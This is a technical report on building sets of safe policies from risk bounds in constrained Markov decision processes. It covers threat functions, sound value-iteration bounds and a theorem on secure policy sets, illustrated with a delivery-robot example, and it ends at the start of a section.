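# Constructing safe policy sets from risk bounds in constrained Markov decision processes

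## Unsafe states, risk bounds and why one restricts a set of policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in an uncertain world. In many applications, some states are unsafe, such as those in which a robot hits a wall or the pressure in a chemical plant gets high enough to cause an explosion. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, an agent can seldom be certain of avoiding these states. Designers therefore often set a maximum acceptable probability of entering one. One way to enforce this limit is to compute in advance a set of policies that all satisfy it, then let the agent seek reward using any policy in the set.

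### The model and a running example

An MDP consists of states, actions and transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. It depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Each action also earns a reward r(s, a). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Some policies also use the whole history of the run, which helps an agent that tracks the danger it has already faced. The horizon T is the number of steps in a run. Many authors also discount rewards by multiplying the reward of step k by γᵏ, for some γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Setting γ to 1 removes discounting.

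The running example is a delivery robot that makes a ten-step trip, going either slow or fast at each step. A slow step earns nothing and carries no risk. A fast step earns a reward of 1, even if the robot crashes on that step, and carries a 1% chance of a crash, which ends the run. Rewards are undiscounted, and the robot always knows which step it is on. The only unsafe state is "crashed".

The *risk* of a policy is the probability that an agent following it from the start state enters an unsafe state within the horizon. For the robot, this is the probability of a crash during the trip. The *risk bound*, written c, is the largest risk the owner accepts, here 5%. A policy is *safe* if its true risk is at most c, regardless of how the policy was obtained.

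### Expected danger and the probability of an accident

A constrained MDP adds a second quantity to the model. In the plain words of a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), there are several reward functions: one sets the objective and the rest limit what policies can do. With a single limit, on a non-negative danger d, the usual problem is

$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{T}\gamma^k r_k\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{T}\beta^k d_k\Big]\le c,$$

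where r_k and d_k are the reward and the danger of step k, β is a discount factor for danger, and E_π is the average over runs of policy π. The limit applies to expected accumulated danger. A risk bound looks different:

$$P_\pi\big(\text{the agent enters an unsafe state at some step } t\le T\big)\le c.$$

Most papers constrain the expected accumulated cost. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list more than twenty algorithms for this constraint and four for constraints on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. They call the latter quite challenging to solve directly.

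A policy can satisfy a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and still violate a limit on expected total danger. Suppose a vehicle can drive through floodwater and carry on, each step in the water counts as one unit of danger, and both limits are 0.05. If a policy stays dry in 99 runs out of 100 and spends ten steps in the water in the remaining one, its probability of ever entering the water is 0.01, well within the limit, but its expected danger is 0.10, twice the limit.

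Without discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps is never less than the risk, which is the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once. This follows from Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Summing the probability of being in an unsafe state over the steps of a run gives the expected number of unsafe steps. So a policy that keeps this number below c also keeps the risk below c, which is how Wachi and colleagues relate the two problems. A designer who has only tools for expected danger can therefore use them on a risk bound and will err on the side of caution, by a factor of ten in the floodwater case.

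Expected danger equals risk when entering an unsafe state adds a danger of 1 and ends the run, and nothing else adds danger. A run's accumulated danger is then 1 if the agent entered an unsafe state and 0 if it did not, so its average is the probability of entering one. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this for undiscounted danger in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011, first published in 2005). The equality also holds when the run continues, if danger is counted only on the first visit to an unsafe state. Chow, Nachum and colleagues do this in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by adding one bit to the state that records whether the agent has already been in a hazardous region. The delivery robot's crash ends its run, so its 5% can limit either risk or expected danger.

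Discounting understates the probability of a crash. With β = 0.9, a crash at step ten counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A policy that crashes in 10% of runs, always at step ten, therefore has a discounted danger of 0.035. It meets a limit of 0.05 even though its actual risk is twice that limit. It follows from a proof in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) that the discounted danger is exactly the probability of an accident in a run of random length, which stops with probability 1 − β before each step, including the first. That may suit a machine with no fixed working day, but for a trip of ten steps the right choice is β = 1.

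The choice of constraint matters in practice. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) had to extend their own training method for humanoid and flying robots because the earlier version could only limit expected accumulated cost, while the natural requirement for a robot is a limit on the probability of a collision.

Authors also differ on where the risk is measured from and for how long. Geibel and Wysotzki require the bound to hold from every state in a chosen set, and warn that such a policy may not exist. Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safe Dynamic Programming*, drop the fixed horizon and bound the probability of hitting a forbidden state before reaching a target, a property they call p-safety. The robot's bound is the simplest case, with one start state and ten steps.

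A risk bound applies across many runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee that each run stays within it. If a robot's policy has a 5% risk of crashing on each trip, the robot will crash on one trip in twenty in the long run, and the low risk does not make those crashes less severe. Stricter formulations require safety with probability 1, which usually reduces reward.

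### Why a penalty does not keep the bound

A simpler alternative to a risk bound is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, then maximise reward in the ordinary way. One might expect a large enough λ to make the agent avoid unsafe states.

A penalty coefficient λ fixes the rate at which the agent trades danger for reward, as *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues. It does not directly limit the level of danger, as a risk bound does. The λ that would produce a risk of 5% depends on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about penalty coefficients in general.

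Geibel and Wysotzki found the right weight by searching, since the risk bound alone does not indicate it. In a six-by-six grid with a bound of 13%, they maximised a weighted sum of value and negative risk. They began with no weight on value and raised it step by step until the risk from some cell crossed the bound, which stopped the search at 0.64. The search worked because the algorithm kept a separate estimate of the risk at every stage, which a plain penalty does not include.

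Sometimes no penalty coefficient recovers the solution of the constrained problem. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level between 0 and 1. The solution lies strictly inside the interval. If the limit is replaced by a penalty λ sin x, the minimum for every λ below 1 is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For every λ above 1 it is at 0, where sin x is 0 and the limit is satisfied, but cos x takes its worst possible value. At λ = 1 both endpoints are minima, but the constrained solution is not.

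That example depends on a bulge in the trade-off curve, which an MDP with randomised policies does not have, but a related failure can still occur. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a place between them. Tossing a fair coin at every choice solves the problem. If the two requirements are replaced with fixed rewards for being in each region, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, which always has a best policy that never randomises. Such a policy leaves the middle by the same exit every time and never visits the other region. At some reward weights the coin-tossing policy is also among the best, but policies that break the requirements do equally well, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. Risk bounds can cause the same problem, because the best policy under a bound often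 has to randomise in some state to use exactly the risk it is allowed.

In experiments, results are sensitive to the penalty coefficient. Achiam, Held and colleagues, in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), trained a simulated robot on the Ant-Circle task with several fixed penalties. A coefficient of 1 gave policies that collected reward but incurred very high constraint costs, while a coefficient of 5 gave policies that never learned to collect any reward. Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues, in *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (2019), trained a simulated car to lap a circuit. The learner crashed in 5% of runs with no added penalty weight, but with a weight of 200 it crashed in 40% and earned about a third less reward. This penalised learner was a baseline for the method the paper proposes. A larger penalty cannot make the optimal policy more dangerous, so the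 extra crashes reflect a failure of training, but someone relying on the penalty would still have had them.

Some penalties work better than fixed ones. One kind applies only to the part of the risk that exceeds the limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth versions of this penalty typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and large coefficients make training noisy and the resulting behaviour too cautious. Lagrangian methods instead adjust the coefficient during training, raising it while the agent breaks the limit and lowering it while the agent is under the limit. Ramirez and colleagues use this approach to illustrate how to target the limit directly. In their classification experiment, adjusting the coefficient achieved the prescribed level, which none of the fixed coefficients they tried did. Chow and colleagues object that a Lagrangian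 policy is safe only asymptotically, so the policies the agent runs before then may break the limit. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it could make the delivery robot crash if training takes place on the robot itself.

As Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, penalties remain a sensible choice when danger is one of several considerations. But a risk bound that someone is accountable for meeting is a different kind of requirement.

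### What a set of policies offers

A single safe policy is often easy to find. For example, the robot never crashes if it always goes slow, but it also never earns any reward. If someone changes its policy to earn more, they have to assess the risk again.

Repeatedly checking whether a policy is safe takes many runs, especially when accidents are rare, because a small probability is hard to distinguish from a slightly larger one. Maeda and colleagues criticize Constrained Policy Optimization for this, since it moves from one policy judged safe to a better one nearby. By their count, it must repeat the check several dozen times on a simple benchmark task and several thousand times on harder ones.

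Restricting the learner to a set of safe policies requires only one risk calculation, done before learning starts. Every policy in the set satisfies the risk bound, so the learner can switch between policies without a separate check for each one. The bound holds for the poor policies tried early in training as well as for the final one.

The same set of safe policies can be reused when the reward changes, because risk depends only on the policy and the transition probabilities. If the robot's owner starts to reward punctuality instead of speed, the same policies are still safe, and only the search for the best of them has to start again. This argument needs no experiment as long as the environment stays the same. Maeda and colleagues present this reuse as an advantage, but their experiments did not change the reward. They moved trained agents to circuits of another shape and to rooms with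 more or fewer obstacles, which is a harder test and one that the guarantee does not automatically cover.

The set of all safe policies is awkward to use because it can't be described by listing the permitted actions at each step. Whether the robot may go fast at step seven, for example, depends on how often it goes fast at the other nine steps. A learner needs such a list to know which actions are open to it in each state without first analysing everything else it might do. Practical constructions therefore give up some safe policies in order to describe the rest state by state. Lyapunov methods do this by spreading the accepted danger over the states, and shields do it by blocking or replacing an agent's actions as it goes.

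In a 2019 preprint, Maeda and colleagues used a *threat function*, which measures the danger of taking a given action and then following a fixed baseline policy. They split the constrained problem into two ordinary MDPs. The "reconnaissance" MDP ignores reward and is used only to measure threat. The "planning" MDP is the original problem with the dangerous actions removed, so any standard learning method can be used to seek reward in it. The conference version, *Reconnaissance for Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues, 2021), relies on a simulator that can deliberately produce rare dangerous events, so the threat function can be estimated without waiting for them to occur by chance. Maeda and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that the planning stage may miss the best safe policy, since that policy may not be in the restricted set.

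## Choosing a baseline policy and computing its threat

The threat of an action depends on what the agent does next. Driving fast towards a wall is fairly safe if a careful driver takes over at the next step, but very dangerous if the next driver keeps accelerating. To give each action a single threat value, a designer fixes a baseline policy η and assumes that it takes over right after the action. This assumption is only for measuring danger. In practice the agent usually keeps choosing its own actions, and the threshold on threat has to allow for that.

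### The threat function and its recursion

Let t be the number of steps the agent has already taken. When the limit is on the probability of an accident, the threat Θ of action a in state s is the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state before the run ends, if it takes a now and follows η afterwards. Let p(s, a) be the probability that the action leads straight to an unsafe state, and let V be the baseline's own risk from a given state. Then

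$$\Theta_t^\eta(s,a)=p(s,a)+\sum_{s'\ \text{safe}}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}^\eta(s'),\qquad V_t^\eta(s)=\sum_a \eta(a\mid s)\,\Theta_t^\eta(s,a).$$

After the last step nothing more can go wrong, so V is 0 in every safe state. The calculation starts there and works backwards.

On the delivery robot's tenth and last step, slow has a threat of 0 and fast has a threat of 0.01 under any baseline. If the baseline chooses between them with a fair coin at every step, its risk on the last step is 0.005. On the ninth step, slow then has a threat of 0.005 and fast has a threat of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005, or 0.01495. Repeating this calculation back to the first step gives a threat of 1 − 0.995⁹, about 0.044, for slow and 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.044, about 0.054, for fast. If the baseline always goes slow, the first-step threats are 0 for slow and 0.01 for fast.

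Most of the threat under the coin-flipping baseline comes from the nine steps after the action. The *excess threat* is the action's threat minus the baseline's own risk when starting from the same state. It measures how much riskier the action is than letting the baseline choose.

| Baseline | Its own risk | Threat of slow | Threat of fast | Excess threat of slow | Excess threat of fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
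| Always slow | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Coin-flipping | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.054 | −0.005 | 0.005 |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* calls this difference an advantage and uses it to decide when a backup policy should override the learner. An action with a small excess threat can still be unsafe. If the baseline crashes in 90% of runs from some state, an action with zero excess threat there also has a 90% chance of leading to a crash.

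When the limit is on accumulated danger, the threat is an expected sum:

$$\Theta_t^\eta(s,a)=E_\eta\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\beta^{\,k-t}d_k\,\Big|\,s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big]=\beta\Big(d(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}^\eta(s')\Big).$$

Here d(s, a) is the danger of the action itself, and V is again the baseline's average threat. The recursion for accidents has the same form, but, as Maeda and colleagues point out, the chance of surviving the step replaces the discount factor β.

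With the exponent k − t, discounting starts at the step being judged. The 2019 preprint by Maeda and colleagues instead defines the threat with βᵏ, which starts discounting at the beginning of the run, but its proof of the safety guarantee relies on a recursion that holds only with k − t. The two definitions agree on the first step and whenever β = 1, as it does for the robot. With β = 0.9, the preprint's definition shrinks the threat of an identical situation by more than half after seven steps. Someone who used that definition to judge each of ten steps separately, but kept the threshold from the proof, could admit policies with about 1.5 times the accepted danger. This report therefore uses k − t from here on.

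### Which policy to use as the baseline

The baseline's risk must be strictly below the allowed limit, but the baseline doesn't have to be good at the task. The always-slow robot, for example, is a suitable baseline even though it is useless at its job. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* requires only that the backup policy be safe from the start state, and the policy need not earn any reward.

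Maeda and colleagues recommend using the policy with the lowest possible risk as the baseline where it is available, because lower threats let more actions pass a given threshold. They also note that any baseline is safe if its risk from the start state is low enough. Finding the minimum-risk policy means comparing every action in every state, which they judged computationally difficult in their navigation tasks, where an agent has to avoid walls and moving obstacles.

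A policy already in use is easier to analyse because its risk only has to be evaluated, not minimised. Wisniewski and Bujorianu show that the risk of a fixed policy is the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits to each state multiplied by the chance of an accident on the next step from there. The coin-flipping robot takes 9.78 steps on average, because a few runs end early, and each step carries a 0.5% chance of a crash, which gives the 4.9% in the table. Records of past runs may be enough to estimate both factors. They are less useful for estimating threat, because they contain no information about actions the policy never took, which are often the ones a designer wants to judge.

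A low-risk policy with a modest reward is often a better baseline than one that already performs well, because the better-performing policy may use up most of the risk bound. The coin-flipping policy, for example, is safe under the 5% bound but leaves only about 0.1 percentage points for riskier behavior.

The third option is a simple rule of thumb. In the navigation tasks, Maeda and colleagues used a random driver that stays on course with probability 0.6, turns left or right with probability 0.2 each, and speeds up or slows down with probability 0.2 each. Its threat is easy to simulate, but they describe the driver as "not necessarily safe". The guarantee requires a low-risk baseline, so a designer who wants the guarantee, and not just a useful warning signal, has to check the rule's risk first.

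### Computing the lowest risk

When the transition probabilities are known, dynamic programming gives the lowest risk and a policy that achieves it. Set V to 1 in unsafe states at every step and to 0 in all other states at the end of the run. Then work backwards:

$$V_t(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s').$$

A sweep is one pass over all the states, and a run of T steps needs T sweeps. In each state at each step, the baseline chooses the action that attains the minimum. For the robot, this action is always "slow", with a risk of 0.

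Some machines have no fixed horizon and run until they finish a task or break down, so V no longer depends on t. The same equation then has one V on both sides and can have several solutions, the smallest of which is the lowest risk. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) lists three standard ways to find it. Linear programming treats the equation as a set of inequalities. Policy iteration improves a policy repeatedly until no change helps. Value iteration starts from a guess and updates it repeatedly until the values settle. Value iteration is the most common in probabilistic model checkers, the programs that compute such probabilities, because it scales best. Linear programming takes polynomial time in theory, but Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call it inefficient in practice.

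### From underestimates to upper bounds

Ordinary value iteration starts with a value of 1 in the unsafe states and 0 everywhere else. After k sweeps, each state's value is the probability of an accident within the next k steps. This leaves out later accidents, so it can underestimate the total risk but never overestimate it. For the coin-flipping robot, stopping after five sweeps would give a risk of 0.025 instead of 0.049. A ten-step horizon requires all ten sweeps. Without a horizon, the usual rule is to stop once a sweep changes no value by more than a small tolerance.

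Value iteration can badly underestimate risk if it stops once the estimate changes by less than a tolerance. For example, a machine that breaks down with probability 10⁻⁷ at every step and runs until it does has a true risk of 1. The first sweep raises the estimate from 0 to 10⁻⁷. This change is smaller than the common tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so the program stops and reports a risk of 10⁻⁷. Measuring the change relative to the current estimate helps, but the program still stops at about 0.09. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) notes that the tolerance generally has no formal relation to the final error.

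Small, ordinary-looking models have the same problem. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives an MDP in which the highest probability of reaching a certain state is exactly 0.75. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, two leading model checkers, PRISM and Storm, returned 0.7248. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, but a user who did not know the exact value could not have told how far off either result was.

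Underestimating a threat may lead the agent to take an action that it should not, while overestimating it only loses the agent some reward. A safety guarantee therefore needs an upper bound on risk, which researchers can compute in several ways.

*Interval iteration* runs two calculations at once, one starting from 0 and the other from 1. Each sweep keeps the lower numbers below the true risk and the upper numbers above it, so the error is at most the gap between them. A user can stop at any time and use the upper numbers, which are valid but may overstate the risk. The method can be slow. On the example with the true value of 0.75, both programs needed roughly 300,000 iterations.

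The upper numbers can also get stuck above the true risk. Suppose the robot's trip had no end and the robot could wait forever at no risk. Its lowest risk would be 0, but waiting leads back to the same state, which starts with the value 1, so every sweep returns 1. This can be fixed by first finding the states from which the agent can avoid danger indefinitely and setting their risk to 0. A graph search is enough to find them, because they depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the upper and lower numbers then converge to the same answer.

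Quatmann and Katoen's *sound value iteration* needs no starting value for the upper bound. For a fixed policy, it works as follows. Call a run undecided if the agent has not entered an unsafe state but still could. For each state, let pₖ be the probability of an accident within k steps, and qₖ the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps. If u is the highest risk of any undecided state, then the risk from a given state is at most pₖ + qₖu. Applying this to the riskiest state gives u ≤ pₖ / (1 − qₖ). Since the riskiest state is unknown, the method takes the largest such ratio over all undecided states. For the machine that breaks down with probability 10⁻⁷, one sweep gives p₁ = 10⁻⁷ and 1 − q₁ = 10⁻⁷, so the ratio is 1. The smallest ratio gives a lower bound, which is also 1, so the calculation is finished. Interval iteration would need more than 100 million sweeps before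 its upper and lower bounds nearly agreed. This example is extreme, and on practical benchmarks Quatmann and Katoen report an average speed-up of about 20%.

*Optimistic value iteration* takes the quickly computed underestimate, guesses slightly higher values, and tests them. If another sweep raises none of the guessed values, they are all valid upper bounds. In an example by Hartmanns and Kaminski, the true value is 0.5. After four sweeps, the estimate was 0.42 and the guess was 0.47. The next sweep raised the guess to 0.476, so it failed. Five sweeps after the first guess, under a stricter tolerance, the estimate had reached 0.474 and the new guess was 0.524. Another sweep lowered this guess to 0.519 and raised none of the others, which proved that the new guesses were valid upper bounds.

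The test works because raising any number before a sweep can never lower a number after it. The numbers from sweeps that start at zero therefore never exceed those from sweeps that start at the guess, which never rise above the guess. Since the numbers that start at zero climb towards the true risk, the true risk cannot exceed the guess. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) builds on this by using a list of such numbers as a certificate, which anyone can check with one sweep without trusting the program that produced it.

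Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ask for a list that passes this test and is also within some ε of the lowest risk. Since a sweep does not raise the numbers, every state has at least one action for which the average number over next states is no higher than the state's own number. A policy that always takes such an action can serve as the baseline, and its risk in every state is at most the listed number. Averaging the listed numbers over an action's next states then gives an upper bound on that action's threat.

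The remaining source of error is rounding in the computer's arithmetic. Kohlen and colleagues round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and use a proof assistant to check the method all the way to low-level code. In doing so, they found a subtle omission in the published pseudocode for sound value iteration, which shows up on one of 78 benchmark models.

### Estimating threat by simulation

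Many environments are too large for sweeps over every state, or exist only as a simulator. The threat of an action under a fixed baseline is still easy to estimate by simulating many runs. In each run, the agent starts in state s, takes action a, and then follows the baseline until the run ends. The fraction of runs with an accident estimates the threat.

The standard error of a threat estimated from n runs, the typical size of its random error, is √(Θ(1 − Θ)/n). If the true threat is 0.001, 10,000 runs contain ten accidents on average, and the standard error is about 0.0003, nearly a third of the threat. Reducing it to a tenth of the threat takes about 100,000 runs for just one action in one state. With only 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance of seeing no accidents and estimating the threat as zero.

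Regression spreads the computation over many states. A designer samples many starting states, simulates runs from each, and fits a function that predicts the accident rate from the state and the action. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the fixed baseline keeps the targets from shifting during training. Maeda and colleagues trained neural networks this way on paths five steps long, in tasks whose episodes last 100 or 200 steps, so the fitted threat leaves out any later collision. Short paths make it easier to tell actions apart, though Maeda and colleagues may have had other reasons for using them. Over 200 steps, a random driver would probably hit a wall from almost anywhere, and every action would look equally bad. But the fitted threat is not an upper bound on the risk for the whole episode, and they call the resulting policies "approximately safe".

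A guarantee fails if the function underestimates the threat where it matters, even if it fits well on average. If dangerous shortcuts yield high reward, a reward-seeking agent will tend to find the ones whose threat the function has underestimated.

Another approach, temporal-difference learning, uses the recursion after every step to update a state's estimate from the next state's estimate. It makes better use of each run, but information about accidents can spread back to earlier states only after accidents have happened. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) makes this objection to Geibel and Wysotzki's risk function, because the agent has to visit error states repeatedly to learn it. In the paper's examples, these states are car collisions, helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies.

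Threat is much easier to estimate with a simulator that can start in any state. Suppose one trip in a thousand takes the delivery robot over an icy bridge, where a fast step has a threat of 0.5. About ten of 10,000 simulated trips from the depot would cross the bridge, far too few to measure that threat accurately. If all 10,000 runs start on the bridge, the standard error is 0.005. The estimate needs no correction for the artificial start, because threat is a probability *given* the state, and in an MDP what happens next doesn't depend on how the agent reached that state. This is why the 2021 conference version by Maeda and colleagues relies on a simulator. The method is impractical with a physical robot, because someone would have to put it on the ice thousands of times.

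### Adding up the threats from separate hazards

Moving obstacles make the state space grow very quickly. If an agent and each of eight obstacles can be in a thousand different configurations, the joint system has 10²⁷ states. The agent and a single obstacle have only a million. Maeda and colleagues therefore compute a threat for each obstacle alone and add the results:

$$\Theta_t^\eta(s,a)\;\le\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Theta_t^{\eta,n}\big(s^{(o)},s^{(n)},a\big),$$

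where s⁽ᵒ⁾ is the agent's own state and s⁽ⁿ⁾ is the state of obstacle n. This is Boole's inequality again, with a collision with each obstacle as one of the events. If every moving obstacle behaves in the same way, one threat function serves for all of them, and the sum can cover a room with three obstacles or fifteen without new simulations.

The sum is nearly exact when the threats are small and the hazards are independent. Eight independent obstacles with a threat of 0.01 each give a sum of 0.08, and the true probability of hitting at least one is 0.077. The sum overestimates the risk much more when one mistake can trigger several hazards at once. Maeda and colleagues treated a wall as a set of immobile points, so that one threat function could handle a circuit of any shape. Suppose a car has a 10% chance of hitting the wall and covers four of these points when it does. The sum counts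 each accident four times and comes to 0.4. If the designer marks points twice as densely, the sum becomes 0.8, although the risk of a crash is the same. The sum measures the expected number of points hit, not the probability of a crash, so it can exceed 1. Treating each stretch of wall as a single hazard would avoid the multiple counting, but the designer would then need a threat function for each shape.

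The theorem also requires two conditions so that each pair of agent and obstacle can be simulated separately. Obstacles must move independently of one another given the agent's state, and the baseline must choose actions based only on the agent's own state. If the agent could swerve to avoid one obstacle, its chance of hitting a second would depend on where the first was, and simulating only the second would give the wrong probability.

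A baseline that cannot observe obstacles has a high threat. Suppose the car will collide with an obstacle if it drives straight on for two more steps. The random driver does this with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, whereas a driver who could see the obstacle would turn. The threat function therefore marks as dangerous many situations that an attentive agent could handle easily, and summing over obstacles exaggerates the danger further. The restriction applies only to the baseline, and the policy that later seeks reward may use everything the agent can observe. Using a baseline that reacts to obstacles requires the joint calculation, which may be worth doing for two or three obstacles but is usually infeasible for eight.

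## Setting the threshold that keeps every policy in the set within the bound

After finding the threat of every action, a designer must decide how much threat to allow. The obvious rule is to allow any action whose threat is at most the risk bound c. Each allowed action looks acceptable by itself, because if the agent takes it and then follows the baseline, the probability of an accident is at most c.

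This rule fails for the delivery robot. With the always-slow baseline, a fast step has a threat of 0.01 throughout the trip, which is under the bound of 0.05. The robot may therefore go fast at all ten steps, and it then crashes on about 9.6% of its trips (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If a fast step carried a 5% chance of a crash, the rule would still allow it, and the risk could reach 40%. The threats are correct, but each is calculated as if the robot goes slow after a single fast step.

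Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe the same failure in shields that evaluate each action separately. In one of their examples, the lowest achievable risk is 10%. Taking either of two risky actions raises the risk to 19%, and taking both raises it to 27.1%, so under a limit of 20% each action is acceptable only if the agent skips the other. They also tested a shield that limits how much any single action may raise the lowest achievable risk. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, this shield allowed every action of an agent that ignored safety, and the agent reached a bad state with probability 47.9%.

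### How excess threats add up

We can measure the risk of a policy π by tracking, as the agent follows π, the probability of an accident if the baseline took over from the current state. This probability starts at V₀(s₀), the baseline's own risk, and jumps to 1 if the agent enters an unsafe state. At the end of the run it is 1 if there was an accident and 0 if there wasn't, so its average final value over many runs is the risk of π.

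Just before step t + 1, the meter reads V_t(s_t). After the agent takes action a, the average reading is the threat Θ_t(s_t, a), by the definition of threat. The average change is therefore Θ_t(s_t, a) − V_t(s_t), the excess threat of the action. Adding up the changes over the whole run gives

$$\text{risk}(\pi)=V_0^\eta(s_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}E_\pi\big[\Theta_t^\eta(s_t,a_t)-V_t^\eta(s_t)\big],$$

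where a run that has already ended in an accident contributes 0 from then on. For accumulated danger the same identity holds with a factor βᵗ in front of each expected excess threat.

If the robot always goes fast and the baseline has a risk of 0, each fast step has an excess threat of 0.01. The robot reaches the second step with probability 0.99 and the third with probability 0.99², so the total risk is 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹), or 0.096. With the coin-flipping baseline, the calculation starts from 0.049, and ten excess threats of just under 0.005 add another 0.047. The total is the same because a policy's risk doesn't depend on which baseline the designer compares it with.

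Reinforcement learning researchers call this identity the performance difference lemma and usually apply it to reward. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) credit it to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002), and use it to measure how far a learner falls short of the expert it imitates. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) notes that versions for a fixed number of steps appear throughout the literature.

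The averages in the identity are over the states that π visits, which may be very different from those the baseline visits. For example, a robot that goes fast may reach the icy bridge at a busier hour. Records of the baseline's runs therefore aren't enough to determine the total of π's excess threats. A threshold avoids this problem by limiting the threat in every state the agent might reach.

Heck and colleagues use the same sum with the lowest-risk policy as the baseline, so that no excess threat is negative. They add up the terms along one observed run, weighting each by the probability of the run so far, and call the result the incurred risk. This cannot exceed the policy's total excess risk, so a policy is certainly unsafe if its incurred risk is greater than the bound minus the baseline's risk. A low incurred risk does little to show that a policy is safe, because the policy may take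 high-risk actions in unobserved runs.

### Secure actions and the secure policy set

Maeda and colleagues keep a threshold on threat but make it much smaller than c. Let x_t be the threshold at step t. An action is *secure* if its threat is no greater than that:

$$A_t(s)=\{a:\Theta_t^\eta(s,a)\le x_t\}.$$

A state is secure if it has at least one secure action. The *secure policy set* contains the policies that take only secure actions in secure states and follow a cautious rule in all other states. The cautious rule is necessary because the agent must act even when no action is secure. For example, a robot already sliding on ice may have no action with a threat below 0.005.

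The 2019 preprint has two versions of the set, with different cautious rules:

- In the broader version, a policy may choose any mixture of actions whose average threat is no higher than the baseline's.
- In the narrower version, it must take the *fallback action*, which is the action of least threat.

Suppose that in some state going slow has a threat of 0.2, going fast has a threat of 0.4, and the baseline chooses each half the time. The broader version lets the robot go fast up to half the time, while the narrower one requires it to go slow. The least threat is never above the baseline's average, so the broader version contains every policy in the narrower one.

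The preprint also counts an action as secure only if it meets the threshold at every step of the run. The definitions above instead treat each step separately, which the proof allows. Treating steps separately matters when the threshold changes during the run.

### The theorem and its proof

The guarantee depends on how often a policy departs from the baseline. The usual measure is the *total variation distance* between their action probabilities in a given state:

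$$d_{TV}(\pi,\eta)=\tfrac12\sum_a|\pi(a\mid s)-\eta(a\mid s)|.$$

This distance is the amount of probability one would have to move between actions to turn η into π. It is 0 if the two policies behave identically and 1 if they have no action in common. If the baseline η always goes slow and π goes fast with probability 0.3, the distance is 0.3.

Theorem 1 of the preprint assumes that every action the policy may take at the start has a threat of at most x₀. For every policy π in the broader set, it then gives

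$$\text{danger}(\pi)\le x_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\beta^t x_t\,E_\pi\big[\mathbf 1(s_t\text{ secure})\;d_{TV}(\pi,\eta)\big],$$

where danger(π) is the expected discounted danger, and the indicator **1** is 1 in a secure state and 0 elsewhere. For the probability of an accident, the same bound holds for the risk with β = 1.

The proof applies the identity from above one step at a time.

1. *The start.* The baseline's own risk plus the first expected excess threat is simply the average threat of π's first action. Each of the actions it may take there has a threat of at most x₀, so the average is at most x₀.
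2. *Later states that are not secure.* Here π follows the cautious rule, so its average threat is no higher than the baseline's. The expected excess threat is zero or negative, and dropping it can only raise the bound.
3. *Later states that are secure.* The expected excess threat is the sum of (π(a | s) − η(a | s)) Θ_t(s, a) over all actions. Actions that π takes less often than the baseline contribute zero or less, so they can go too. Actions that π takes more often must be secure, so their threats are at most x_t. The total extra probability that π gives them is exactly the total variation distance. The expected excess threat is therefore at most x_t times that distance.

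The theorem follows from multiplying each term by βᵗ, averaging over the states that π visits and adding up the steps. Maeda and colleagues prove it by working backwards from the last action, after which the choice of policy makes no difference, but they use the same inequality at each step. They note that in some environments a policy reaches the bound exactly, so nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the environment. In others the bound is loose, because step 3 ignores the threat of the actions that π avoids. With the coin-flipping baseline, for example, an early fast step has a threat of 0.054, but its excess threat is only 0.005.

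### From the theorem to a single threshold

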